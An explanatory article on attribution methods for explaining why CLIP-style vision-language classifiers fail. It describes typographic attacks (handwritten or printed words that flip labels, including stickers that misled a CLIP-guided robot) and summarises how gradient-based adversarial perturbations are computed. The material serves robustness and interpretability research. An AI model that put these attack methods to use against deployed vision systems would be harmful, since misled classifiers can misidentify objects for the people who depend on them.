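# Attribution methods for explaining robustness failures of vision-language classifiers

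## How does a zero-shot image classifier work, and how is it misled?

A vision-language classifier is a neural network that labels a picture by comparing it with written class names. The best-known one is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. CLIP recognises a wide range of objects without further training, but it makes errors that a person would not make. It can label a picture according to a word on a scrap of paper instead of the object beside it, and a change to the pixels too faint to see can change the label.

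Attribution methods trace a network's output back to its causes. Some score each region of the image, and others score each internal part of the network. Researchers apply them to errors like these to learn what the network responded to. The scores are useful only where they match what the network computes.

### From picture to label

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. Image and text embeddings have the same number of entries, so a picture can be compared directly with a sentence. The text encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and the image encoder is either a vision transformer or a ResNet, an older convolutional design (Azuma and Matsui, 2023, *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*).

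OpenAI trained both encoders together on 400 million pictures from the web with their captions. At each step, as Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) summarise in *Not What You Asked For*, the encoders process a batch of N pictures and their N captions. Training then adjusts both networks so that the N true pairs become more similar and the mismatched pairs become less similar. This contrastive training uses no list of classes, and it rewards any feature of a picture that helps to pick out the right caption, including lettering. For example, if a caption repeats the words on a shop sign in the photograph, recognising the letters is an excellent way to match the two. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* attributes the models' bias towards text to web captions, which often repeat the visible words without describing the content.

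To classify a picture, a user first puts the name of each candidate class into a template, which gives prompts such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, and the image encoder does the same for the picture. The classifier then chooses the class whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's embedding. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This is called zero-shot classification because nobody has trained the system on these classes. *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* reports that the procedure gave 87.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes of small images.

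A softmax function converts the similarities into probabilities. If **x** is the embedding of the picture and **w**ᵢ the embedding of class i among n classes, the probability of class i is

$$p(y=i \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{x})/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(\cos(\mathbf{w}_j,\mathbf{x})/\tau)}$$

CLIP learns the temperature τ in training, and a small τ magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.01 and a picture has a similarity of 0.28 with one class and 0.24 with the only other class. Dividing the gap of 0.04 by τ gives 4, so the first class is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the second and receives 98% of the probability. A class may therefore receive a high probability because of a slight difference in angle.

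Prompt wording affects the answer too. The original CLIP paper supplied 80 templates, and a common practice, which *Less is More* (2023) follows, is to average the embeddings of all 80 prompts for a class and rescale the result to length 1. The answer also depends on which classes the user lists, and the classifier always picks one of them, even if none fits.

### Inside the vision transformer

A vision transformer first cuts the image into equal squares. The model's name usually includes their width in pixels, so ViT-B/32 uses squares of 32 by 32 pixels and ViT-L/14 uses squares of 14 by 14. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 49 squares in ViT-B/32 and 256 in ViT-L/14. A linear map turns each square into a vector, called a patch token, and the network adds information about the square's position to it. The network also uses one more vector, the class token, which starts with the same learned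 values for every image and so initially holds no information about the current one.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and one MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network). An attention head moves information between tokens. For each receiving token, it computes positive weights over all the tokens that sum to 1, then adds a weighted sum of transformed copies of those tokens to the receiving token. If a head's weights for the class token concentrate on the patches that cover a sticker, the head moves information from the sticker into the class token. The MLP block processes each token separately, so it can transform information already in a token but cannot add any from elsewhere in the image.

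Heads and MLP blocks do not replace a token's vector. They add to it, and the running total is the residual stream. For the class token, after L layers with H heads each, the total is

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{z}_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{a}_{l,h} + \mathbf{m}_l\right)$$

where **z**₀ is the starting vector, **a** with indices l and h is what head h of layer l added, and **m** with index l is what that layer's MLP block added. A final normalisation and a linear map turn **z** into the image embedding **x**. So the vector that decides the label is, up to that last step, a plain sum with one term for each internal part. The terms are not independent, however, since every layer computes its contribution from what earlier layers have already written into the stream.

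### Words in the picture

A typographic attack is text placed in an image so that the model answers with the word instead of the object. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described it in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, after Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that the model was learning to read. In a famous example, a Granny Smith apple has a paper label with the word "iPod" on it, and the zero-shot classifier answers "iPod". The team had expected this kind of attack because they had found single neurons in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. OpenAI stressed in its announcement of the research, *multimodal neurons*, that the attack needs "no more technology than pen and paper".

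To measure how often this works, Goh and colleagues automated the attack, printing a word at eight fixed positions over ordinary photographs. For a photograph of a chihuahua, the model's top answer was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. With the word "pizza" printed over the picture, "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5% and "pizza" rose to 83.7%. When the word "iPod" was printed over a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Across 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the word "trash" changed the answer to "waste container" in 95.4% of cases while altering 7.59% of the pixels. Other words succeeded less often, such as "shark" (62.2%) and "meow", which was aimed at "Siamese cat" (46.5%).

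These rates reflect effective attacks rather than typical ones, because the team chose the words by looking for neurons sensitive to text and searching class names for ones that worked well. The rates also come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on top of CLIP's image features, whereas the apple example used the zero-shot classifier. The image encoder was a ResNet, with no patch tokens or class token like those described above.

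Four years later, *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested zero-shot classifiers more broadly, using photographs of everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. Nine people took the pictures with different smartphones, indoors and outdoors. The dataset has 1,162 images with 660 object labels and 206 attack words, some relevant to driving, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn". An earlier collection of real photographs by Azuma and Matsui had 1,000 images but only 100 objects and 100 words.

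SCAM is useful for explaining errors because every photograph exists in three versions. The SCAM version has a handwritten word on a note. In NoSCAM, the researchers painted over the writing with the colour of the note, leaving the object, the background and the note in place. In SynthSCAM, they typed the same word back onto the blank note in a standard font, matching the colour of the ink. Only the lettering differs between a NoSCAM picture and its SCAM partner, so if the classifier's answer changes, the lettering is the cause.

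The test offers two options, the object's name and the attack word. Westerhoff and colleagues ran 99 vision-language classifiers on it and found that handwriting lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average, and typed words by about 36. Some of the individual results, in per cent:

| Model | Training data | No text (NoSCAM) | Handwritten (SCAM) | Typed (SynthSCAM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
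| RN50 (a ResNet) | OpenAI | 97.76 | 36.61 | 22.39 |
| ViT-L-14 | OpenAI | 99.14 | 40.14 | 26.61 |
| ViT-L-14 | CommonPool XL | 99.48 | 74.68 | 68.56 |
| ViT-B-32 | LAION-2B | 98.45 | 74.68 | 56.16 |
| ViT-B-16 | LAION-2B | 98.71 | 69.16 | 52.28 |
| ViT-B-16-SigLIP | WebLI | 99.22 | 81.40 | 75.45 |

Individual models varied widely around the average. OpenAI's ViT-L-14 lost 59 points and chose the written word for about six photographs in ten, while the same architecture trained on other data lost 25. SigLIP, a successor to CLIP with a different contrastive loss, was more robust than CLIP on average when both had the same training data. The number of parameters made no visible difference. Larger notes did more harm than smaller ones, and models with smaller patches tended to be more vulnerable. However, the patch-size comparison covers only six models, and one of the largest, ViT-bigG-14,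 does not fit the trend.

The near-perfect scores without text are partly due to the format, since telling a clock from a taxi is easy when these are the only choices. With full class lists, accuracy is much lower even before text is added. Azuma and Matsui tested ViT-B/32 on ten standard datasets and found that adding wrong labels to the images reduced its average accuracy from 61.55% to 34.59%. Both experiments show a large effect, but their percentages are not comparable.

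Much research uses typed text as a stand-in for handwriting because pasting a word into an existing dataset is easy. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that typed text is a fair substitute, and their data support this for identifying which images are vulnerable. Among classifiers with more than 90% accuracy on the clean images, the typed and handwritten words had the same outcome on about 85% of images on average. In nearly all the remaining cases, the typed word misled the classifier and the handwritten one did not, so synthetic tests overstate how often real handwritten notes would mislead these classifiers.

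"iPod" may not be an error, since the word is in the picture and a list of single class names leaves no room for "an apple with a label on it". There is evidence that the model still represents the object. Azuma and Matsui left CLIP's encoders unchanged and learned one artificial word to insert before each class name in the prompt, which raised accuracy on real photographs with misleading labels from 46.82% to 64.52%. The image embeddings were identical in both runs, so they must already have contained usable information about the object that the ordinary prompts missed. The answer is still wrong for someone who wants the object's name, and it can have physical consequences. Iranmanesh and Liu put printed stickers in a simulated home where a robot used CLIP to identify things. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes, and the robot sometimes delivered the wrong object. They selected those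 59 episodes from 1,199 to rule out other causes of failure, so the figure applies only to that subset.

Chatbots that accept images inherit some of the weakness from their image encoders. LLaVA is an openly available chatbot built on an OpenAI CLIP encoder. On SCAM's pictures, the accuracy of its 7-billion-parameter version fell from 97.50% to 58.43%, while that of its 34-billion-parameter version fell only from 98.97% to 84.85%. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o lost less than 3 percentage points.

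### Changes too small to see

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to pixel values that alters the model's answer. To keep it small, researchers set a bound, most often in the l-infinity norm. If δ is the list of all changes, one for each colour value of each pixel, the condition is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

so no single value may move by more than ε, but all of them may move at once. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and it is customary to divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A bound of 1/255 therefore allows one step on the original scale. A red value of 120 may become 119 or 121. No smaller change would survive in the file, and nobody could see this one.

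Such a change can work because an image has so many values. *Pixels still beat text* describes the usual method, which is to compute the derivative of the desired class's probability with respect to the image, change the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeat until the classifier's answer changes. If gᵢ is the derivative with respect to value i, then changing each value by a small amount δᵢ raises the probability by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ. Under the l-infinity bound, this sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which makes it ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the sum can be large even though each value adds very little.

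Xu and Sun (2025), in *Navigating the Trade-off*, a review of eight papers on defences, report that a perturbation within 1/255 is enough to change CLIP's prediction, and that perturbations too faint to notice can sharply reduce classification accuracy or make classification fail altogether. The size of the drop depends on the perturbation bound, the number of attack steps and the list of classes, so an accuracy under attack means little without these details. Retraining CLIP on perturbed images makes it more resistant but usually lowers its accuracy on clean images somewhat. According to *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, images altered to match one class description also match related descriptions, which suggests that the perturbation moves the embedding towards a meaning and not just towards one string of text.

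The recipe requires access to the model's derivatives, whereas a typographic attack can be made with a marker. Where the change appears in the image matters more for explaining the resulting errors. Planted text occupies a known part of the image, so the experimenter can draw a box around it. An l-infinity perturbation is usually spread over the whole image, because the bound limits how much each value can change but not how many values can change.

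### Where in the image, and where in the network

SCAM's opening illustration shows a clock beside a note that reads "taxi". The classifier assigns 87.6% to "taxi" and 12.4% to "clock", which at a temperature of 0.01 corresponds to a gap of about 0.02 in cosine similarity. Feature attribution scores each region of the image by its contribution to that gap, often as a heatmap, and the experimenter knows in advance that the note should stand out. Component attribution instead scores each head or MLP block in the network. The researcher can't tell from the photograph which components should score highly, so they have to switch a component off, or overwrite its output, and measure how the prediction changes.

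The answers are largely independent of each other. An experimenter can't tell from a heatmap centred on the note which heads carried the word into the class token, or from a list of heads which patches they drew on. The first question is harder to pose for an adversarial perturbation. A heatmap may still show where the evidence for the wrong class appears to lie, but the experimenter has no box to compare it with, because the perturbation covers nearly every pixel. Switching off a component and measuring the effect works the same way for both attacks.

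## Which parts of the image drive a wrong answer?

For a typographic attack, the most useful output to divide among image regions is the written word's score minus the object's score, because the classifier scores the word above the object whenever this difference is positive. Many published heatmaps explain only one of the two scores, which can considerably change how much is attributed to each region.

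Suppose a photograph shows a cat next to the word "goose", and the classifier has to choose between "cat" and "goose". An experimenter covers the cat, the word or both, and records the scores each time. The numbers in this example are made up. Each score is a cosine similarity divided by a temperature of 0.01, so if "goose" scores 3 higher than "cat", it gets about 95% of the probability.

| Visible in the image | Goose score | Cat score | Goose minus cat |
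|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Object only | 20 | 26 | −6 |
| Text only | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| Both | 27 | 24 | 3 |

With both the word and the cat visible, the model answers "goose" and the gap is 3. Covering the word lowers the gap by 9, to −6, and corrects the answer. Covering the cat raises the gap to 8, so the cat's presence lowers it by 5.

Covering the cat leaves the goose score at 27, so the cat seems irrelevant to that score. When the word is covered, the cat raises the goose score from 18 to 20, perhaps because any animal fits "goose" better than an empty picture does. A heatmap of the goose score could therefore mark the cat as weak evidence for "goose", while a heatmap of the gap would mark it as strong evidence against. Both heatmaps would be correct, but the gap determines the answer.

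### Attention maps

The simplest heatmap displays the attention weights of the last layer, which set how much of each patch token a head copies into the class token. For one head, the weight of patch i is

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i/\sqrt{C})}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{C})}$$

The head computes the query **q** from the class token and a key **k**ᵢ from each token. These vectors have C entries each. The head also transforms each token into a value vector **v**ᵢ, multiplies each value vector by its attention weight, and adds up the results.

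This formula does not include the class name, so the photograph of the cat has the same attention map for "goose" as for "cat". The map also ignores the value vectors, so a patch can have a large weight even if the vector it passes on barely changes either score. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Grad-ECLIP* that CLIP puts nearly all its attention weight on a few patches, although other patches may hold important information. An older method, Rollout, combines the attention maps of all layers to partly account for how earlier layers mix the patches, but its result still does not depend on the class.

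A similarity map brings in the class name by comparing it with each patch. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, define such a map as

$$A_i = \mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{t}$$

where **f**ᵢ is the image encoder's feature vector for position i before the encoder pools the positions into one embedding, and **t** is the embedding of the class name. Despite the name "text-guided attention", the formula contains no attention weights. At the end, CLIP's vision transformers keep only the class token and discard the patch tokens. Zhao and colleagues object to similarity maps for this reason: a patch can resemble the class name even if the prediction made no use of it. Background patches sometimes resemble the class name more than the object's own patches do.

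### Gradients and Grad-ECLIP

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an internal value changes slightly. Grad-CAM, a widely used method for convolutional networks, weights the features at each position by such gradients. The final patch tokens in CLIP's vision transformers don't affect the score, so they have no gradient. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied Grad-CAM one layer earlier, but the resulting maps highlighted many unrelated points. Their own method, Grad-ECLIP, starts from the class token and works back to the patches.

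The derivation begins with the running sum in the residual stream. Let P stand for the final normalisation and linear map, and let **o** with index l be what the attention heads of layer l add to the class token. If P were exactly linear, the image embedding would split into separate parts:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx P(\mathbf{z}_0) + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P(\mathbf{o}_l)$$

This version of the sum leaves out the MLP blocks. The similarity S between the image and a class name then also splits into one part per layer. For images, Grad-ECLIP uses only the last layer, because adding earlier layers made the heatmaps noisier and less faithful.

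The next step approximates S by a weighted sum of the entries of the last attention output, written simply as **o**. The weights should make the approximation change at the same rate as S when **o** changes, so each weight has to equal a derivative:

$$S \approx \sum_c w_c\, o_c, \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}$$

But **o** is already a sum over patches, because attention adds up value vectors. Replacing each entry of **o** by that sum gives

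$$S \approx \sum_i \Big( a_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic} \Big)$$

The term in brackets is the contribution of patch i. It is large if the patch has a large attention weight and its value vector points in a direction that raises the score. Unlike the attention weight, the contribution depends on the class name through the derivatives.

Zhao and colleagues then set negative contributions to zero and replace the sparse attention weights with a looser version. They rescale the products **q**·**k**ᵢ so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, and call the result λᵢ. The final score of patch i is

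$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

The looser weights depart from the derivation, but they make more of the relevant regions visible. With the original weights, the heatmap was as sparse as the raw attention map. Because the scores no longer add up to an approximation of S, the map is better read as a ranking of patches than as a division of the similarity among them. The method also runs the layer with one attention head instead of the usual twelve. With all twelve, the heatmap also highlighted some of the object's surroundings. The unmodified network may use that context, so the cleaner map is not necessarily more accurate.

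Grad-ECLIP sets negative values to zero, which can hide the parts of an image that count against a wrong answer. An experimenter can apply it to the "goose" score minus the "cat" score by taking the derivatives of that difference. The word would then stand out, but the cat, which lowers the difference, would look the same as a blank wall. A second map for "cat" minus "goose" would reveal the cat. Subtracting a finished cat map from a finished goose map gives a different result, because each map has already lost its negative values.

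Gradient methods are fast because they rely on a local approximation. On one graphics card, Grad-ECLIP took about 0.017 seconds per image, while RISE, which scores regions by repeatedly covering random parts of the picture, took 6.2 seconds. However, the derivatives describe the effect of a very small change, so they may not predict the effect of a large one, such as removing a whole word from a picture.

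### Masking regions with CCI

Masking removes a region of the image and measures how the score changes, rather than approximating the effect. A single patch is often too small to change the score much, and covering a region with a black rectangle adds a new object that can itself change the prediction. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi) addresses both problems with Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI).

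CCI first groups the patch tokens into regions of similar content with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It then hides one region at a time inside the network. Before a head converts the products **q**·**k**ᵢ into weights, CCI sets the products for the hidden patches to minus infinity. Their weights become 0, and the weights of the remaining tokens grow so that they still sum to 1. The class token then cannot collect information directly from the hidden patches, and CCI does not need to black out part of the image.

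If s is the original similarity with the class name and sₖ is the similarity with group k hidden, the weight of group k is its share of the total drop:

$$\Delta s_k = s - s_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \Delta s_j}$$

Every patch in the group receives this weight in the heatmap. In the example, hiding the word lowers the goose score by 7 and hiding the cat does not change it, so the word receives a weight of 1 and the cat 0. For the gap, the drops are 9 and −5, so the weights are 2.25 and −1.25. Drops with opposite signs partly cancel in the denominator, so the weights can become very large when the total is near zero.

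*Concept Regions Matter* uses seven groups and reports in its supplementary material that results are stable for any number from three to ten. According to the supplement, CCI hides patches only in the final transformer block, whereas the main paper describes hiding them in every layer. By the final block, other patches have had many layers to absorb information from the hidden group, and the class token has already collected some of it, so hiding the group only at that point may understate its effect.

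Removing one region at a time can also understate the importance of duplicates. If the word "goose" appeared on two signs, covering either one alone might leave the goose score almost unchanged, so both signs would seem unimportant.

### Shapley values, Banzhaf values and FIxLIP

The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to deal with duplicates. It treats the regions as players who join a team one at a time, and averages what each region adds over all possible orders of joining. In the cat example, the word raises the gap by 8 if it comes first (from 0 to 8) and by 9 if it comes after the cat (from −6 to 3), so its Shapley value is 8.5. The cat lowers the gap by 6 if it comes first and by 5 if it comes after the word, so its Shapley value is −5.5. The two values add up to 3, the gap for the complete picture. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the gap with everything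 shown and the gap with nothing shown.

For the goose score alone, the word's Shapley value is 8 and the cat's is 1. The cat therefore appears as mild evidence for "goose" in this explanation but as strong evidence against it in the explanation of the gap between the two scores. For the cat score, the word's value is −0.5 and the cat's is 6.5. Subtracting these from the goose values gives 8.5 and −5.5 again. Separate explanations of the two scores can therefore be combined into an explanation of the gap, provided that both keep their negative values.

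With n players, and with ν(T) for the output when only the players in T are visible, the general formula as Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, give it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} p_{|T|}\,\big[\nu(T\cup\{i\}) - \nu(T)\big]$$

For the Shapley value, the weight of a combination with t members is

$$p_t = \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{t}}$$

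The Banzhaf value gives every combination the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. It equals the Shapley value when there are only two players, as in the cat example, but the two usually differ when there are more. Calculating either value exactly requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ combinations. The 49 patches of ViT-B/32 give about 560 trillion combinations, so in practice researchers estimate the values from a sample of them.

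Players can also affect each other's contributions. The interaction between the cat and the word is

$$\nu(\text{both}) - \nu(\text{cat}) - \nu(\text{word}) + \nu(\text{nothing}) = 3 - (-6) - 8 + 0 = 1$$

The word raises the gap by 1 more when the cat is visible than when it is not. An ordinary heatmap gives each region a single number, so it cannot show that the word's effect depends on whether the cat is visible.

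*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIxLIP, which scores pairs of inputs for CLIP. The inputs include text tokens as well as image patches, so FIxLIP can score a patch on a sign together with "goose" in the prompt "a photo of a goose". A high score for that pair would link the patch to the class name and not to the rest of the template.

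FIxLIP hides random sets of tokens, records the similarity each time, and fits a simple formula to the results. If M is the set of visible tokens, the formula is

$$\hat{\nu}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i\in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

with one coefficient per token and one per pair. The fit minimises the average squared error over random masks in which each token stays visible with probability p. At p = 0.5, all masks count equally. A higher p favours masks that hide little, which Baniecki and colleagues recommend considering because an image with most of its patches missing is unlike the pictures that CLIP learned from.

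If the cat and the word are the only two players and the output is the gap, the fit is exact, with a constant of 0 and coefficients of −6 for the cat, 8 for the word and 1 for the pair. FIxLIP turns these into an ordinary heatmap by adding p times a token's pair coefficients to its own coefficient. At p = 0.5, this gives 8.5 for the word and −5.5 for the cat, the same as the Shapley values. At p = 0.8, it gives 8.8 and −5.2, which no longer sum to 3. Raising p towards 1 brings the scores closer to those of plain removal, which are 9 for removing only the word from the complete picture and −5 for removing only the cat.

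An image of 196 patches and a text of 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs, so FIxLIP often restricts the fit to the most important tokens or to the 5,880 pairs that join a patch to a text token. It also uses the fact that CLIP encodes images and texts separately. Encoding 100 masked versions of the image and 100 of the text, then comparing every image with every text, yields 10,000 similarities from only 200 encodings. Baniecki and colleagues report that this makes the computation 5 to 20 times as efficient as conventional estimation of Shapley interactions.

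Thies and colleagues have since improved the fitting method by replacing the linear formula with an ensemble of decision trees, from which they can calculate the pair scores exactly. On 200 image and caption pairs, their estimates were more faithful than FIxLIP's original fit for the same number of calls to the model. An extra step to correct the trees' remaining errors made the computation take about ten times as long without improving the result.

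### Errors on ordinary pictures

Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to find out whether CLIP's mistakes come from the object or its surroundings. They studied natural variation, such as a new background or a smaller object, rather than adversarial attacks, which search for changes that fool the model.

One study computed a heatmap for the class that CLIP wrongly predicted and compared it with an outline of the foreground from GroundedSAM, a tool that outlines objects named in a prompt. An error counted as foreground-driven if the heatmap overlapped more with the foreground than with the background, and as background-driven otherwise. For foreground-driven errors, the language model GPT-4o then judged whether the true and predicted classes look alike.

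When CLIP gives a wrong answer, the heatmap may highlight the object or the background. CLIP labelled a chimpanzee as a siamang, a type of gibbon, with the heatmap correctly centred on the face. It labelled a park bench as a croquet ball, with the heatmap on the grass. Right answers can also depend on the background, as when CLIP identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the water around it.

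The foreground can include objects other than the correct one, because the prompt for GroundedSAM covers them too. When CLIP labelled a polar bear as a bucket because of a bucket in the picture, the error therefore counted as foreground-driven. An error caused by a sticky note with a misleading word might well be counted the same way.

For CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder, only 9.1% of errors on ImageNet were background-driven, while 46.6% were confusions between classes that look alike. CounterAnimals is a set of animal photographs divided into easy and hard backgrounds according to CLIP's accuracy. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of errors in the easy set and 7.26% in the hard set, a gap that should be much larger if unfamiliar backgrounds caused the difference in accuracy.

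To vary one factor at a time, Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark called COVAR. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image editing model to place every object in 20 settings, including a desert, a living room and a railway track. They then made 11 further versions of each picture, for example by flipping it, changing the viewpoint or shrinking the object, which brought the total to 396,000 images. A workshop version by Agarwal and colleagues gives the results for 18 variants of CLIP, including several SigLIP models. The averages over these 18, in per cent, are as follows for four of the eight subsets:

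| Change to the picture | Accuracy | Background-driven errors | Range across variants | Confusions of similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 59.0 | 18.5 | 14.0–36.0 | 47.7 |
| Also upside down | 43.2 | 17.5 | 13.2–36.1 | 44.4 |
| Also from a new viewpoint | 29.7 | 19.6 | 14.4–34.7 | 32.6 |
| Also with a smaller object | 31.1 | 35.1 | 28.4–50.7 | 25.2 |

The error columns give shares of errors, not of all images. The workshop version defines the last column as a share of foreground-driven errors only, while the main paper treats it as a share of all errors.

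Turning the pictures upside down or changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy a lot without making background-driven errors much more common. Shrinking the object nearly doubled the share of background-driven errors. In one case, CLIP recognised an African elephant on a railway track but labelled a smaller version of the elephant as a freight car. In Agarwal and colleagues' figures for small objects, background-driven errors were more common than confusion between similar classes for 14 of the 18 variants. These figures don't support their description of such confusion as the main source of error in every subset.

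Larger models were more accurate, but their errors were not consistently less background-driven. Patch size seemed to matter more. Among models trained on the DataComp-1B dataset, 50.7% of ViT-B/32's errors on small objects were background-driven, compared with 30.5% for ViT-B/16.

Part of this effect may come from the measurement. COVAR shrinks objects by a factor of up to eight, so an object that filled an image 224 pixels wide may be only 28 pixels wide. Patches in ViT-B/32 are 32 pixels wide, so any patch that contains the object also contains background. A heatmap made of these patches must overlap with the background even if the model used only the object.

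The division also depends on CCI. On Waterbirds, a set of birds placed on unusual backgrounds, the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* compares CCI with TextSpan, which decomposes CLIP's image embedding. For the misclassified pictures, CCI put an average of 0.164 of its score on the background and TextSpan only 0.042. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a strength of CCI, but without independent evidence that the background caused those errors, the comparison shows only that the methods disagree. Their heatmaps also explain only the predicted class, so they locate evidence for "freight car" but don't show whether the elephant was still strong evidence for the right answer.

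### Errors under attack

Heatmaps are most intuitive when the image contains misleading text. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM-style maps consistently shift from the object to the text in such images. The maps for a version of CLIP retrained on adversarial perturbations were smoother and less concentrated, but text still interfered with them.

In 2024, Yu and colleagues reported an early version of the same observation for adversarial perturbations. They compared text-guided attention maps before and after an attack and found that the highlighted area moved to another object or to the background, or disappeared. In one picture, it moved from the correct object to an incorrect one, and the label changed. They showed this on example images. They computed the maps only for the true class, so a missing highlight means that the evidence for the right answer had weakened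 but does not show where the evidence for the wrong answer is.

They then trained CLIP with a penalty on differences between its map of a perturbed picture and the original model's map of the clean picture. Across 16 datasets, this improved accuracy under attack by 9.58% over the best earlier method. The result is only indirect evidence that the shift contributes to the error, because the penalty also pushes the underlying features back towards their clean values, which could make the model more robust whether or not the location of the highlight matters.

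Newer tests of other attacks show similar shifts. *XSPA* (2026) changes only a sparse, X-shaped set of pixels. The Grad-CAM maps became more diffuse or moved away from the main object, and compact peaks broke up into several weaker ones, both for large animals and for small targets such as phones and stop signs. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) deforms the picture with subtle wrinkles. This reduced the accuracy of four CLIP models by 32 to 54 percentage points, and the attention maps moved from the object to local textures or the surroundings.

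A further attack, X-Shift, weakens the claim that the classifier fails because its attention moves. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) optimises a perturbation to move the heatmap while aiming to keep the prediction right. On CLIP ViT-B/16, the similarity map moved from the object to background patches chosen to match a text the attacker picked. Maps from three other kinds of method also drifted, including RISE, which doesn't use CLIP's internal features. The heatmap can therefore move without causing an error, and it was in the right place when the classifier labelled the chimpanzee as a siamang.

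### Location and use

A heatmap shows where the evidence is in an image, but not how the network used it. From a few heatmaps of bananas, Zhao and colleagues infer that CLIP prefers the yellow colour to the curved shape. A photograph can't settle this, because the highlighted region contains both. Their better evidence comes from comparing a colour drawing, where the highlight fell on the yellow surface and not on the black outlines, with a pencil sketch without colour, where it fell on the curve.

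The same ambiguity affects the word beside the cat. A bright spot on the sign could mean that the network responded to the letters or to a white rectangle. A second photograph with a blank sign, like those in SCAM, can distinguish these possibilities. Even if the letters are responsible, early layers might turn them into a representation of a bird before it reaches the class token, or attention heads might copy the spelling to the class token, where later layers interpret it. Both processes would highlight the same patches.

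## How can a heatmap be checked against a known cause?

CCI and TextSpan gave different estimates of how much the background contributed to CLIP's errors on Waterbirds, and their heatmaps alone could not show which was more accurate. To choose between methods, researchers test them for faithfulness, the degree to which a heatmap matches what the network computes. The weakest tests check only whether the heatmap depends on the network. Others compare the heatmap with the position of an object, or measure how the prediction changes when researchers remove the highlighted pixels. The strongest tests use images in which the experimenter planted the cause of the error and can remove it.

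### Randomised networks

A network stores what it has learned in its parameters, so its heatmaps should change if someone replaces the parameters with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built a test on this idea, three years before CLIP. They illustrate it with a function of two inputs:

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

The gradient with respect to the inputs is (w₁, w₂), so the explanation changes when these parameters change. By contrast, an edge detector traces the same outline of a cat in a photograph whatever the network has learned. Because the outline follows the cat, it could easily be mistaken for an explanation.

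One version of the test randomises the layers cumulatively, usually starting from the output, until no learned parameters remain. Another randomises a single layer and leaves the others unchanged. In both versions, the experimenter compares the heatmaps from before and after, for example by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels the same way and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. A companion test trains a second network on shuffled labels and compares its heatmaps with those of the original.

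According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because they were independent of both the parameters and the training data. Both methods alter the gradients as they pass back through the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to the parameters. For one of these methods on an Inception network, the rank correlation fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to HiT, a vision transformer designed for patch-level interpretability, and also found low rank correlations. None of these networks is a vision-language classifier.

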